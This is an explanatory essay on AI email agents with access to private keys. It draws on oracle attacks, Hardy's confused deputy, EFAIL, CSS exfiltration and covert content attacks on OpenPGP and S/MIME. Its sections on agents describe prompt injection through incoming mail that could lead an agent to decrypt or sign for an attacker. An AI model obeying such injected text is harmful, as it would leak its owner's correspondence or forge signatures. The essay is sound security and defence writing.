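# AI email assistants with private keys: decryption oracles, signing oracles and the confused deputy

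## Private keys, oracles and deputies: the ideas needed

Only the sender and recipients can read end-to-end encrypted email. The sender's software encrypts the message before it leaves the machine, so the mail servers along the way handle only ciphertext. The two main standards, OpenPGP and S/MIME, both use key pairs. Each user publishes a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and keeps secret a private key, which decrypts those messages and creates the user's signatures.

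Stealing the private key defeats the whole arrangement. But since 2000 researchers have also described attacks that don't require stealing it. The attacker instead gets the key's owner, or the owner's software, to decrypt something and send back the result, or to sign something unintentionally. An email agent is a language model connected to a mailbox through tools that let it read, search, draft or send mail. Text in an incoming message can change what the model does, so if the agent can also use its owner's private key, a stranger's message might cause it to misuse the key in the same way. Judging how real this danger is requires two ideas, the oracle from cryptography and the confused deputy from operating systems.

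### How a message gets its protection

Public-key encryption is slow, so both standards apply it only to something short. Wouters, Huigens and colleagues, in *RFC 9580*, the OpenPGP standard of 2024, set out the sequence. The sender's program generates a random session key, which it will use for this message and no other. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and puts the results at the front of the message. Then it encrypts the body with a fast symmetric cipher, one that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, under a key derived from the session key. The recipient's program works backwards: the private key recovers the session key, and the session key recovers the text. S/MIME follows the same plan, as Schaad (2019), in *RFC 8551*, describes it, under the name "content-encryption key". (A revision of that document by Ramsdell and Turner (2026), *S/MIME 4.0 Message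 Specification*, was in draft in July 2026.)

Decryption applies the private key only to a short string at the front of a message, not to the body. Anyone who can get the key applied to that string can read the body.

To sign a message, the sender's program computes a hash, a short digest that changes if the message changes, and uses the sender's private key to make a signature from it. The recipient's program recomputes the digest and checks it against the signature with the sender's public key. According to Schaad, a signature provides authentication, message integrity and non-repudiation of origin, which means that the signer cannot credibly disown the message later. These properties concern only a key and a string of bytes, so a signature is no evidence that the key's owner read the message, let alone agreed with it, though people who receive signed mail naturally assume it is.

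A message can be both signed and encrypted. *RFC 9787*, a 2025 guide for developers of mail programs by Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen, tells them to sign first and then encrypt, so that the signature stays confidential and a server that alters the message in transit is unlikely to break the signature by accident. Encryption alone proves nothing about the sender, because Bob's public key is public and a stranger can encrypt a message to him as easily as a friend can. It is therefore a mistake for software to treat successful decryption as a sign that the sender is trustworthy. *RFC 9787* treats an encrypted message without a valid signature as unverified and does not count it as confidential.

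Two practical details matter later. The first is that senders usually encrypt to themselves as well. Otherwise Alice could not reread her own message to Bob in her Sent folder. Gillmor and colleagues call this a common and simple practice, and Schaad recommends it for S/MIME. If K is the session key and M the message, what travels is

E_Bob(K), E_Alice(K), S_K(M)

where E is public-key encryption to the person named and S_K is symmetric encryption under K. Either private key opens the message. Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019), in *Re*, a study of attacks on encrypted mail, point out what follows for an attacker who has captured the ciphertext: both Alice and Bob are worth approaching.

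"The private key" is often two keys. Gillmor and colleagues require mail programs that generate S/MIME certificates to make separate ones for encryption and signing, and a single OpenPGP certificate can hold a different key for each purpose. A program may therefore be able to decrypt its owner's mail but not sign for them, or the reverse.

### Oracles

In cryptography, an oracle is anything that answers queries using a secret it does not disclose. A decryption oracle is a person or system that an attacker can get to decrypt ciphertexts of the attacker's choosing and reveal all or part of the result. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker learns a secret message by submitting other ciphertexts to the oracle and observing how it decrypts them.

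Katz and Schneier (2000), in *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack Against Several E-Mail Encryption Protocols*, describe the adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker has intercepted a ciphertext C and wants its plaintext P = D(C), where D is decryption. They submit ciphertexts C₁, C₂ and so on, receive the decryption of each, and work out P from the answers. They may use each answer to compose the next query. This does not require a weak cipher, and Katz and Schneier stress that their own attack is independent of the encryption algorithms. It exploits the way the standards chained blocks of text together, which made the ciphertext malleable, meaning that a change to it produced a predictable change in the plaintext.

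The definition only forbids the attacker from submitting C itself, because there would then be nothing to work out. Email has no such rule, so anyone who has copied an encrypted message can mail it to Bob again under a new name. Bob is protected by his own judgement, since he will presumably notice that a stranger has sent him a private letter from Alice and will not quote it back. Müller and colleagues report that people in the field have generally accepted the risk for this reason. The system's security has therefore partly depended on a reader who understands the mail, which raises the question of what happens when the reader is a program.

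An oracle can help an attacker even if it reveals very little. In RSA, a public-key system, the public key is a pair of numbers n and e, and the private key is a number d. Decrypting a ciphertext c means computing c to the power d, modulo n. Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard*, showed that an attacker who does not know d can still obtain the result, given an oracle that returns one bit for each ciphertext submitted, indicating whether it decrypts to a block in the format the standard prescribes. Version 3.0 of SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections, was vulnerable. The attacker recovers the plaintext without copying the private key from the server.

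An oracle can also be a person. In *Implementation of Chosen-Ciphertext Attacks against PGP and GnuPG*, Jallad, Katz and colleagues describe the recipient of an email as an unwitting "decryption oracle", and most attacks on encrypted mail before AI assistants depended on a person replying.

A signing oracle, the counterpart for signatures, is a person or system that an attacker can lead to sign content the attacker has chosen. The attacker wants a valid signature on a particular text to show to somebody who will believe it. Müller and colleagues observe that anyone who quotes the original message in a signed reply is already a signing oracle to some extent, because the signature also covers the quotation.

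Theft of a key and misuse of a key call for different defences. A third party with a copy of the private key could, as Gillmor and colleagues put it, decrypt messages meant to be confidential and forge messages that appear to come from the user. The copy works anywhere for as long as people use the matching public key, whereas an oracle performs one operation at a time and only while it keeps answering. But the usual precautions against theft do little to prevent misuse through an oracle. A smart card can keep the key in isolated hardware from which no one can copy it, but the card will still perform the operations that the connected software requests. Replacing a stolen key shuts the thief out of future mail, but it doesn't stop misuse through an oracle, because the oracle will use the new key.

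### Hardy's compiler

The other half of the problem is how a program with a legitimate permission comes to use it for someone who lacks it. The standard example is a story that Norm Hardy calls "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, which was stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used and record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Customers were not supposed to write in that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let it write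 to files in its own home directory.

The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

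Hardy then looks for the faulty line of code and cannot find one. The programmers could not have barred the compiler from writing in other people's directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. They could not have barred it from writing in SYSX, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code, and because someone with proper access to the directory might legitimately want output there. The compiler could have checked for BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to amend the compiler whenever another was added. The output code was correct until the staff granted the licence, and to see that it had become wrong they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

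According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the licence from the system's staff, and could not state which one it was using for a given request. He therefore called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

The engineers first tried a patch, a system call that let a program "switch hats", or declare which of its two authorities it was using for a request. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But the patch did not generalise, because some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and there were kinds of authority besides access to files.

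The problem is now called ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to whatever a program does, whoever prompted the action. *Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, tells a simplified version of the story, in which the compiler's job includes updating the billing file, and attributes the problem to "too much ambient authority". The licence in Hardy's version was also ambient. It was meant to let the compiler write its statistics, but it also applied when the compiler wrote to whatever file a customer named.

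Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The slides give the example of a file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file. The staff give the compiler a capability for STAT, which it uses when it writes statistics. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to write to BILL cannot supply a capability for it, because they have none. Because the request includes the permission, the compiler does not need to work out from a file name whether the customer may write to that file.

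A private key in a mail program can easily become ambient authority. If the owner unlocks the key once in the morning and the program then decrypts whatever arrives, the permission granted for reading mail covers anything in the right format, whether it is Alice's letter or something a stranger constructed.

### An email agent at work

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the working loop of tool-using agents. Its experiments concern web pages, but the loop is the same for mail. Suppose the owner asks which of this morning's messages need an answer. The software around the model combines that request with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one text, and gives it to the model. (The tools may come from an MCP server, a program that offers them to an assistant through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol.) The model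 generates a continuation, which may be a structured request to use a tool, for instance to list the inbox. Ordinary software carries out the request and appends the result to the text. The model continues from the longer text, perhaps with a request to open one of the messages, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the owner.

If the mail is encrypted, some program with access to the private key has to decrypt it before the model can read it. The model doesn't need access to the key itself, only to a tool that uses it. An attacker looking for an oracle also needs only access to such a tool.

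When the model writes its answer, its input contains the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the bodies of several emails, some of them from strangers. Lan and colleagues call this "context flattening", meaning that material of high and low privilege sits in one sequence and the model has limited ability to treat some of it as commands and the rest as information. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. With an email agent, the text arrives in a message, so the attacker needs no access to the agent beyond the ability to email its owner.

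In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that the comparison between the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which executes them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it can never interpret the data as a command. This works because a database engine processes the two differently. A language model processes instructions and data in the same way, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark some of the text as data, train the model to give priority to instructions from the proper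 source, or try to detect attacks. These measures can make injection harder, but David C regards them all as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain.

Things can go wrong when an agent handles hostile material even without prompt injection. Writing about an attack on a coding agent, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted a reader's objection that the term did not fit, because the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website. He preferred to call it a "confused environment attack". The distinction is also useful for email, where a fault in the surrounding software can expose a decrypted message even if the model never followed an attacker's instructions.

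### How far the comparison with the compiler goes

David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and much of Hardy's analysis does apply. The agent has authority over a mailbox and perhaps a key. Someone with less authority supplies an input, and the agent acts on it with its own permissions, so no access control has to be bypassed. The fault also arises in a similar way. A model that summarises mail and has no tools can be misled into writing a bad summary. Connecting the same model to a tool that sends or signs mail creates a new danger without any change to the model, much as the compiler's output code became faulty when the staff granted the licence.

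The attacker's position is different with an email agent. At Tymshare, the customer who invoked the compiler also named the billing file, and had some authority of their own. An email agent's owner invokes it, and the attacker is a third party who has only supplied material for the agent to read.

The larger difference is that the compiler followed a fixed program. A customer could influence where it wrote only through the file name, and an engineer could in principle have listed every place where the code opened a file. The contents of the customer's source code did not affect which files the compiler opened. A language model interprets everything in its input, so any sentence in any message could influence its next action. According to Lan and colleagues, the confusion in the traditional case is about which principal the deputy is serving, whereas in an agent's case it is about what the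 principal intended. Interpretation also has an advantage. The compiler would overwrite the file for anyone who typed its name, but a model may disregard an injected instruction or warn its owner about it. How often it does so has to be measured.

Hardy could rely on capabilities because the compiler's programmers knew the purpose of each write and could attach the right capability to it. If an agent holds one capability for decrypting any message and another for sending mail to any address, a model that has been reading strangers' text still decides when to use them. Capabilities help only if something outside the model issues them narrowly, for a specific message and recipient.

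David C passes on a simpler rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading mail from unknown outsiders would then have no access to privileged tools. This is close to the hat-switching call at Tymshare and seems likely to meet the same difficulty. An inbox contains messages from dozens of people whom the owner trusts to different degrees, and an agent asked to summarise them all reads them together. If its privileges drop to those of the least trusted sender, it can do very little. That may well be right where a private key is involved, but the assistant then can't do much of what people want it for.

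David C concludes that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a confusable one, and that they should plan for the worst an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. The first claim is a judgement about current models, not a proven result. The planning advice holds either way, and it is stricter than the common precaution of keeping secrets out of an agent's reach. Willison endorses one version of that precaution, which is not to expose SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines) or cloud credentials to the environment in which an agent runs. This guards against an agent copying a key, but an agent that can have a mail program decrypt or sign messages can still use a key it cannot see.

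Whether the deputy is a person, a mail program or a language model, four questions bring out what an attacker can get from it.

1. Who holds the key? It may be on the owner's own device, or on a server that decrypts for a whole organisation. The answer fixes what a thief would have to break into, and how many people's mail is at stake.

2. Who can cause its use? This is often a much larger group than the people who hold it. If software decrypts every message on arrival, it includes everyone who knows the address.

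3. What is the output channel, the route by which the result reaches the attacker? It might be a reply, a bounce message or a web request. A decrypted letter that appears only on its owner's screen has leaked nothing. The customer at Tymshare had no such channel and needed none, since the damage lay in the writing itself, but an attacker who wants to read a message or show off a signature has to get something back.

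4. What check stands between request and use? It may be a person's attention, a confirmation button, a rule in the software or nothing at all. The mere presence of a check settles little. Tymshare's operating system performed one before it opened the billing file, and the request passed, because the check concerned the compiler's permission and not the customer's.

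## Altered messages that come back decrypted: the reply attack of 2000 and EFAIL

In the attack that Katz and Schneier published in 2000, the output channel is the victim's reply. An attacker intercepts an encrypted letter from Alice to Bob, whose mail program decrypts incoming messages automatically. Bob would recognise the letter if it arrived unaltered, so the attacker changes the ciphertext until it decrypts to gibberish, then sends it to him. Bob assumes the message was corrupted in transit and replies to ask what the sender meant to write, quoting the gibberish. Because the attacker knows what they changed, they can work out Alice's letter from the quoted text.

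If Bob leaves out the quotation, the attacker can offer to find the fault and ask for the decrypted file. Katz and Schneier call this "not an unreasonable feat of social engineering". Bob's judgement does not protect him, because he sees no private text.

### The arithmetic of malleability

A block cipher encrypts a fixed number of bytes at a time, eight in some older ciphers and sixteen in AES, the current standard one. A longer message needs some way of chaining the blocks together. S/MIME for many years used cipher block chaining, or CBC. Write C_i for the i-th block of ciphertext, P_i for the matching block of plaintext and D_k for the cipher's decryption under the session key k. The recipient's program then computes

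P_i = D_k(C_i) XOR C_(i-1)

XOR compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. XORing a string with the same second string twice restores the original.

If an attacker changes one bit of C_i, D_k(C_i) changes in a way that nobody without the key can predict. But the previous block, C_(i-1), enters the formula only through the XOR, so flipping one of its bits flips the same bit of P_i and leaves the rest of P_i unchanged.

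Suppose one byte of a message is the digit 1, which computers store as 00110001. At that position D_k(C_i) happens to be 01011010 and the previous ciphertext block has 01101011:

01011010 XOR 01101011 = 00110001, the digit 1

The digit 9 is 00111001, which differs from 1 in a single bit. The attacker flips that bit in the previous ciphertext block:

01011010 XOR 01100011 = 00111001, the digit 9

The attacker needed to know only that the byte was a 1 and where it was, not the key or the value 01011010. However, the change also garbles P_(i-1), because the recipient's program has to decrypt the block that the attacker changed.

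The reply attack runs the same formula in the other direction, with a known alteration and an unknown plaintext. The attacker puts a random block r in front of C_i, so that Bob's program computes

P' = D_k(C_i) XOR r

This looks random because r is random. Once Bob has quoted P', the attacker XORs it with r to get D_k(C_i), then XORs that with the original C_(i-1) to get P_i. Bob's program has already done the decryption, the only step that requires the key. Each block of plaintext depends only on two neighbouring blocks of ciphertext, so the attacker can do this to many blocks in one message. OpenPGP used a different chaining method, cipher feedback (CFB), but the same attack works with a slightly different formula. PEM and MOSS, two other email standards of the period, were also vulnerable.

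Katz and Schneier considered several fixes. Users could stop quoting garbage in their replies, but messages are sometimes damaged in transit, and this defence depends on how people behave. Software could insist on signatures, but that would rule out much legitimate mail. It could also record the session keys it has seen and warn when one reappears, since an attacker who doesn't know the session key has to reuse Alice's. Katz and Schneier thought the storage would become cumbersome, but this is the only one of their proposals that would also catch an attacker who sends Alice's ciphertext back unaltered.

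They recommended adding a hash of the message before encrypting and having the recipient's program check it after decrypting. They acknowledged that the hash gives no protection when a second ciphertext decrypts to the same text as the first. In that case they relied on Bob becoming suspicious when he saw the same confidential message twice.

### What happened when someone tried it

Two years later Jallad and colleagues built the attack and ran it against PGP 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 and against GnuPG 1.0.6, a free program that follows the OpenPGP standard. It worked on uncompressed messages, where one or two replies from the recipient were enough to recover the whole text. A second reply could be needed because the random blocks roughly double the length of the message, and PGP outputs no more bytes than the message's header specifies. The attack also worked when the sender had encrypted a file that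 was already compressed, such as a zip archive, because PGP did not compress such files again.

But both programs compress ordinary text by default before encrypting it, and the attack mostly failed on compressed text. Compression removes redundancy, so damage at one point tends to ruin what follows. In a rough test on about 400 text files, a random change to one eight-byte block made decompression fail about 90% of the time. The files that did decompress were either badly cut short or so close to the original that Bob would have recognised them.

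The 2000 paper treated compression as a minor obstacle, on the ground that the attacker could simply compress Bob's quotation again. Jallad and colleagues, two of whom had written that paper, corrected this. The compressor would never have produced the altered data, so compressing the quoted text does not recover the bytes the attacker needs.

A variant of the attack got round the compression by making GnuPG output the compressed data as if it were the finished text, which would have looked like gibberish to Bob. The variant succeeded every time without GnuPG's integrity check. With the check, GnuPG printed a warning that might have made Bob hesitate, but some of the graphical programs built on GnuPG did not show him the warning.

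Jallad and colleagues say that the attacks failed for "largely fortuitous reasons", because the compression that stopped them had not been introduced as a defence. They also found that a program written strictly from the OpenPGP specification would have been vulnerable even with compression, because the specification required a feature that neither PGP nor GnuPG had implemented. Werner Koch of GnuPG replied on the Bugtraq mailing list in August 2002 that drafts of the standard had included an integrity check, the modification detection code (MDC), since October 2000. GnuPG's developers had already changed their development version to report a failed check as an error instead of a warning. Schneier said in eWeek's *PGP Attack Leaves Mail Vulnerable* that the attack was real but needed some social engineering and a Bob who was not "security savvy".

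### EFAIL: the mail program sends the answer

*Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks that work without a reply from Bob. He only has to open a message, and sometimes click on something in it. His mail program decrypts the captured text and sends it to the attacker in a web request.

The request comes from HTML, the language of web pages, which most mail programs can display. An HTML email may refer to a picture on a remote server, which the mail program requests when it displays the message. The request includes the picture's address, so if the attacker can get decrypted text into the address of a picture on their own server, they receive the text with the request. Poddebniak and colleagues write that until then people had regarded such requests only as a threat to privacy, because they reveal when and where someone has read a message.

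Many mail programs block remote content for that reason, or ask first. Of the 48 programs the team examined, however, 13 loaded remote pictures by default, and the team bypassed the blocking in 22 using less common features of HTML. In August 2018 Poddebniak and colleagues reported that 40 of 47 programs would contact an outside server without any action by the user.

EFAIL is a name for two kinds of attack, which have little in common apart from this output channel.

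One kind of EFAIL attack alters the ciphertext by applying the arithmetic of the one-byte example to whole blocks. The attacker needs to know one block of the plaintext, which is easy with S/MIME because its messages usually begin with the same standard header lines. From that block the attacker can make any number of blocks of chosen text, each next to a block of garbage. They use the chosen text to form a reference to a remote picture, arranged so that the HTML interpreter ignores the garbage. When Bob's program decrypts the result, Alice's letter becomes part of the picture's address.

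S/MIME had no check that would detect these changes. Even if Alice had signed the letter before encrypting it, the attacker could remove the signature, and mail programs generally display messages with missing or invalid signatures. According to the researchers' EFAIL website, a single email to the victim could extract the text of up to 500 captured S/MIME messages.

OpenPGP was harder to attack, because of the same two features that had mattered in 2002. Compression makes the opening bytes harder to predict, and the attacker needs to guess eleven of them. Poddebniak and colleagues found that the most common opening accounted for 31% of 100,000 simulated password-reset messages from Facebook. Among roughly 500,000 real emails from Enron, which are far more varied, the most common opening accounted for under 7%, and the 500 most common together for about 41%. Since one email could hold up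 to 500 guesses, they expected a single email to succeed against some 40% of messages. The website's estimate is about one in three.

OpenPGP's other protection was the modification detection code (MDC). The standard of the time required programs to treat a failed check as a security problem, but did not specify how. GnuPG reported an error, and the mail program determined what happened next. Sixteen years after Koch's reply, the check was in wide use, but five mail programs displayed the text even when the code was wrong or missing, and six accepted an older message format that had no code.

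The other kind of attack, **direct exfiltration**, leaves the ciphertext unchanged. An email can have several parts, so an attacker can place Alice's encrypted letter between parts of their own. The part before the letter ends with an unfinished web address. A vulnerable program decrypts the letter and joins all the parts into one page, so the decrypted letter becomes the rest of the address.

This requires no cryptographic skill or guesses about the plaintext. It worked in Apple Mail on both computers and phones, and in Thunderbird, Postbox and MailMate. The two Apple programs loaded remote pictures without asking, so the letter leaked as soon as its recipient opened the message. Thunderbird and Postbox needed a click, which the attacker could get by disguising what was on the screen. Thunderbird had contained the fault since version 0.1, in 2003. Organisations that decrypt mail at a central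 gateway before delivering it were also at risk. If the gateway simply replaced the ciphertext with the plaintext, 17 of the 48 programs would have leaked it.

Direct exfiltration closely matches Hardy's confused deputy. The mail program decrypts the letter on Bob's authority and lays out the page as the sender of the message directs, without keeping Bob's authority separate from the sender's instructions. One could blame the encryption mode for the altered-ciphertext attack, but in direct exfiltration every component does its normal job and the leak comes from combining the results.

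### How many programs

Published counts of the email programs vulnerable to EFAIL differ. The abstract of the final paper, which Poddebniak and colleagues presented in August 2018, gives 23 of 35 programs for S/MIME and 10 of 28 for OpenPGP, while the EFAIL website gives 25 of 35 for S/MIME. A May 2018 draft of the paper may explain the difference. It also gives a total of 23 for S/MIME, but its text counts 17 programs that leaked without any action by the user and eight that needed a click or an attacker on the network path, which add up to 25.

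The total of 35 makes S/MIME look safer than it was, because ten of those programs do not support it, according to the draft's list of results. Of the 25 that do, 23 had a channel through which plaintext could escape, and only Claws and Mutt had none. However, the researchers did not work out a complete attack for every program with a channel, and they tried some of the harder steps only on popular programs.

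The first fixes were soon bypassed. The Intercept's *In Apple Mail, There's No Protecting PGP-Encrypted Messages* (2018) presented a variant that still worked against GPGTools, the software that adds PGP to Apple Mail. When EFAIL became public, Enigmail, the add-on that then gave Thunderbird its OpenPGP support, already inserted quotation marks between the parts of a message to try to break the attacker's unfinished address. Böck (2018), a security researcher, showed that an attacker could avoid this by using a web form instead of a picture. Enigmail released an update on 16 May, and Böck announced a "trivial bypass" the next day. A further update on 21 May stopped that bypass, though he remained unhappy with the approach. Each patch blocked one way of sending out the decrypted text but left that text on the same page as the attacker's HTML.

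### Authenticated encryption and its limit

The repair for altered ciphertext is authenticated encryption, which Schwenk, Brinkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigation of Attacks on Email End-to-End Encryption*, explain. Besides the ciphertext C, the sender's program computes a short checksum that depends on both C and the secret session key:

t = MAC(k, C)

MAC stands for message authentication code. The recipient's program recomputes the checksum t from the ciphertext and the key k before it releases any text. If the values match, it returns the plaintext. Otherwise it returns only an error. In the one-byte example, the attacker who turned a 1 into a 9 would also have to supply a checksum for the altered ciphertext, which is impossible to compute without k. Bob's program would return an error, so he would have no gibberish to quote and the program would have no HTML to interpret.

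S/MIME 4.0 (2019) and the 2024 OpenPGP standard both include authenticated encryption modes. Schwenk and colleagues point out that these modes have an advantage over patches to mail programs because the sender chooses the encryption mode. Alice can therefore protect her letter without knowing how safely Bob's software handles it.

Still, much depends on the implementation. Some programs pass on the beginning of a long message while they are still decrypting the rest, so the plaintext may already have leaked by the time the integrity check fails. Poddebniak and colleagues recommend switching this off for email. They also warn that an attacker could relabel a message in a new mode as one in an old mode, so that the recipient's program skips the check. To prevent this, they propose deriving a different key for each mode. Messages already sent in the old modes remain malleable, and a program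 that refuses to open them prevents its owner from reading years of correspondence. The problem also persists in practice. CipherMail (2026), which makes an encryption gateway, replaced an EFAIL defence that had been off by default.

Authenticated encryption lets the recipient's program check that the ciphertext is the one Alice's program produced. In direct exfiltration the ciphertext is unaltered, so the checksum matches, and the program decrypts Alice's letter and puts it into a page that a stranger designed. Poddebniak and colleagues say that this attack is independent of the encryption scheme and works against authenticated ones. Like the operating system's check at Tymshare, the checksum doesn't show whether the request is proper.

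Schwenk and colleagues call ordinary email decryption "context-unaware", meaning that a program will decrypt a ciphertext regardless of which message contains it. They propose making decryption depend on the surrounding message too. Researchers showed in 2019 that, without such a safeguard, an attacker can also hide an unaltered ciphertext inside an innocent-looking email and wait for the reply.

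Another approach is to separate the decrypted text from everything else. Web browsers already stop a page from one site from reading a page from another, and Poddebniak and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the parts of an email. S/MIME 4.0 includes such a rule, under which programs should treat encrypted parts as coming from a different origin, but Schwenk and colleagues object that the standard does not explain how this would prevent the attack. In 2020 they still found the defences in mail programs inconsistent. The safest measure on the EFAIL website, though also the least convenient, is to remove the private keys from the mail program and paste each encrypted message into a separate application that decrypts it. This keeps the plaintext out of any program that fetches web content on a sender's instructions.

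### Styling rules alone

Seven years after EFAIL, *Styled to Steal* (2025), a paper at the security conference CCS, showed that the separation was still incomplete. Its attack uses only CSS, the language that sets a web page's fonts, colours and layout. Many mail programs and filters remove scripts from incoming messages but allow CSS because it appears harmless.

The attacker again combines a captured encrypted message with their own material, this time a set of styling rules. If the mail program also applies those rules to the decrypted text, the text's layout can determine which files the program requests from the attacker's server. Each character leads to a different request, so the attacker can read the message from the requests, one character at a time. Nothing unusual appears on the screen. DOMPurify, a widely used filter for removing dangerous HTML, did not block the styling rules.

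The attack extracted PGP-encrypted text from the then-current versions of Thunderbird and KMail. It is less clear which other clients are vulnerable. The abstract of *Cascading Spy Sheets*, a talk on the same research by Trampert, Weber and Schwarz, mentions success on Thunderbird and "two other major email clients". In the talk, Daniel Weber named only KMail as the other success and said that the attack "almost" worked on Apple Mail. Apple Mail leaves PGP to a separate application, and the researchers could not extract the text from that application. This gives some support to the EFAIL website's advice to decrypt outside the email client, although the separation exists because Apple Mail lacks PGP support, not because anyone designed it as a defence.

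Mozilla, whose subsidiary develops Thunderbird, published a fix on 27 January 2026. Mozilla (2026) credits Trampert, Weber, Schwarz and Christian Rossow with the report and rates the impact as moderate. Its advisory makes the attack on Thunderbird sound less alarming than the paper's summary, which reports success without user interaction in some configurations. According to the advisory, the user had to explicitly ask Thunderbird to decrypt a PGP message embedded in the text of a styled email, and also had to have allowed remote content. People may do both when a message otherwise looks incomplete. The fix also went into Thunderbird 140.7.1, for people on the older release line.

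Trampert and colleagues conclude that the defences introduced after EFAIL "remain insufficient" against styling. They recommend isolating every message and never displaying trusted and untrusted content together, which the direct-exfiltration attacks had already made necessary. Styling has since caused trouble in unencrypted mail too. Paganini (2026), in *Webmail CSS Attacks Expose a New Risk for AI-Powered Email Tools*, reports that Gareth Heyes of the security company PortSwigger found ways for a message's styling to affect things outside the message in several large webmail services.

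### The attacker must already have the ciphertext

All these attacks require a copy of the encrypted message, which most strangers lack, so one can object that they are a minor concern. The EFAIL researchers accept the premise, and on their website they answer "Can you read my emails?" with no, because the attacker first needs access to the encrypted mail. Someone who knows only Bob's address cannot use any of the methods described so far.

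They reply that end-to-end encryption exists for exactly this situation. Mail servers usually protect messages in transit but store and process them in readable form. People add OpenPGP or S/MIME in case someone taps a network, breaks into an account or a server, or copies a backup. An attack that only such a person can carry out therefore defeats the encryption in the case Alice and Bob adopted it for.

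The reply seems right to me as far as the purpose of encryption goes, but the objection still says something about scale.

These attacks require some access to the mail's route or storage, which an intelligence agency, a dishonest administrator or a thief with a stolen password might have. A journalist's source may face such an attacker, but most people who receive mail do not. The published cases are demonstrations by researchers. It is hard to establish whether anyone has used EFAIL in a real attack, because an attacker who controls the mail server can delete the malicious message after the victim has opened it.

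An attacker who holds the ciphertext can also wait for a flaw to appear, and may have collected the message years ago. They can target Alice, Bob or any other recipient, and need only one of them to be using a vulnerable program. The message remains exposed for as long as any of these people keeps a private key that decrypts it.

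## Hidden text in an ordinary reply: the covert content attacks of 2019

Bob will probably recognise Alice's encrypted letter if an attacker mails it to him again, so Katz and Schneier turned it into gibberish first. In 2019 Müller and colleagues showed that the attacker can also leave the letter intact and hide it from Bob. Bob receives what looks like a short, friendly question from a stranger. When he answers, his mail program includes Alice's decrypted letter in the reply.

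The researchers call this a covert content attack. Another version obtains Bob's signature instead of Alice's letter, and it works even if the attacker has captured nothing.

### How the letter travels unseen

Email was originally plain text, but since 1992 the MIME standard has allowed a message to have several parts, such as formatted text, pictures and attachments, arranged in a tree. One of these parts can be an encrypted message. Müller and colleagues saw almost no sensible use for such partly encrypted messages, but MIME permits them, and neither OpenPGP nor S/MIME specified how a program should handle them.

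The attacker puts Alice's ciphertext into a message of their own as an extra part and sends it to Bob. Bob's program decrypts that part with his private key, joins all the text into one document and displays it. When Bob replies, the program quotes the whole document, including the decrypted text. EFAIL's direct exfiltration also relied on the program joining the parts, but it sent the text out in a web request, which a mail program can block. This attack sends the text out in the reply itself, and a mail program can hardly do without replies.

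The attacker still has to keep Bob from noticing the letter. In plain text, they can only put it where he is unlikely to look, such as far below the visible message or in the middle of a long quoted conversation. Many people type their answer at the top without rereading what follows. In HTML, the attacker can also include formatting that makes the text after it invisible. The program has put the decrypted letter in the same document, so the formatting hides the letter too. Bob cannot see it when he reads the message or writes his answer, but his reply contains it.

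Some programs kept the parts of a message separate. The researchers got round this in Thunderbird, among others, by writing the message so that it referred to the encrypted part as an embedded picture. The program could not display that part as a picture, but it decrypted it and included the text in the reply.

One reply can leak hundreds of letters, up to the size limit of the mail server. The letters may be years old, and the attack also works on files encrypted with PGP. As with direct exfiltration, authenticated encryption does not help. Encrypting the reply does not help either, because Bob's program will encrypt it, with Alice's letter inside, using the attacker's public key.

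### A signature on text that Bob never saw

Bob's signature on a reply also covers the text he quotes. This is usually harmless, because the email program marks the quotation and his own words show what he thinks of it. Müller and colleagues imagine a commander-in-chief who signs all his mail, and an attacker who wants a signed declaration of war to show to the armed forces. If the attacker sends him the declaration and he quotes it in a refusal, his signature covers it, but nobody will be misled.

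The attack depends on conditional CSS rules, which designers use to give a page one layout on a phone and another on a large screen. An attacker can put two texts in one message, with rules that display one or the other depending on the screen. The commander reads his mail on a phone, sees a harmless question and answers it. His program copies the question, the hidden declaration and the rules into the reply and signs all of it. The attacker forwards the reply to an officer who opens it on a desktop computer, where the rules hide the friendly exchange and display the declaration. The signature is valid because nobody has changed the message since the program signed it.

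Besides screen size, rules can test which features a mail program supports, and one rule specific to Mozilla's software could single out a particular person's mailbox. An expert who examined the message's source would discover the trick, but Müller and colleagues note that the war may have started by then.

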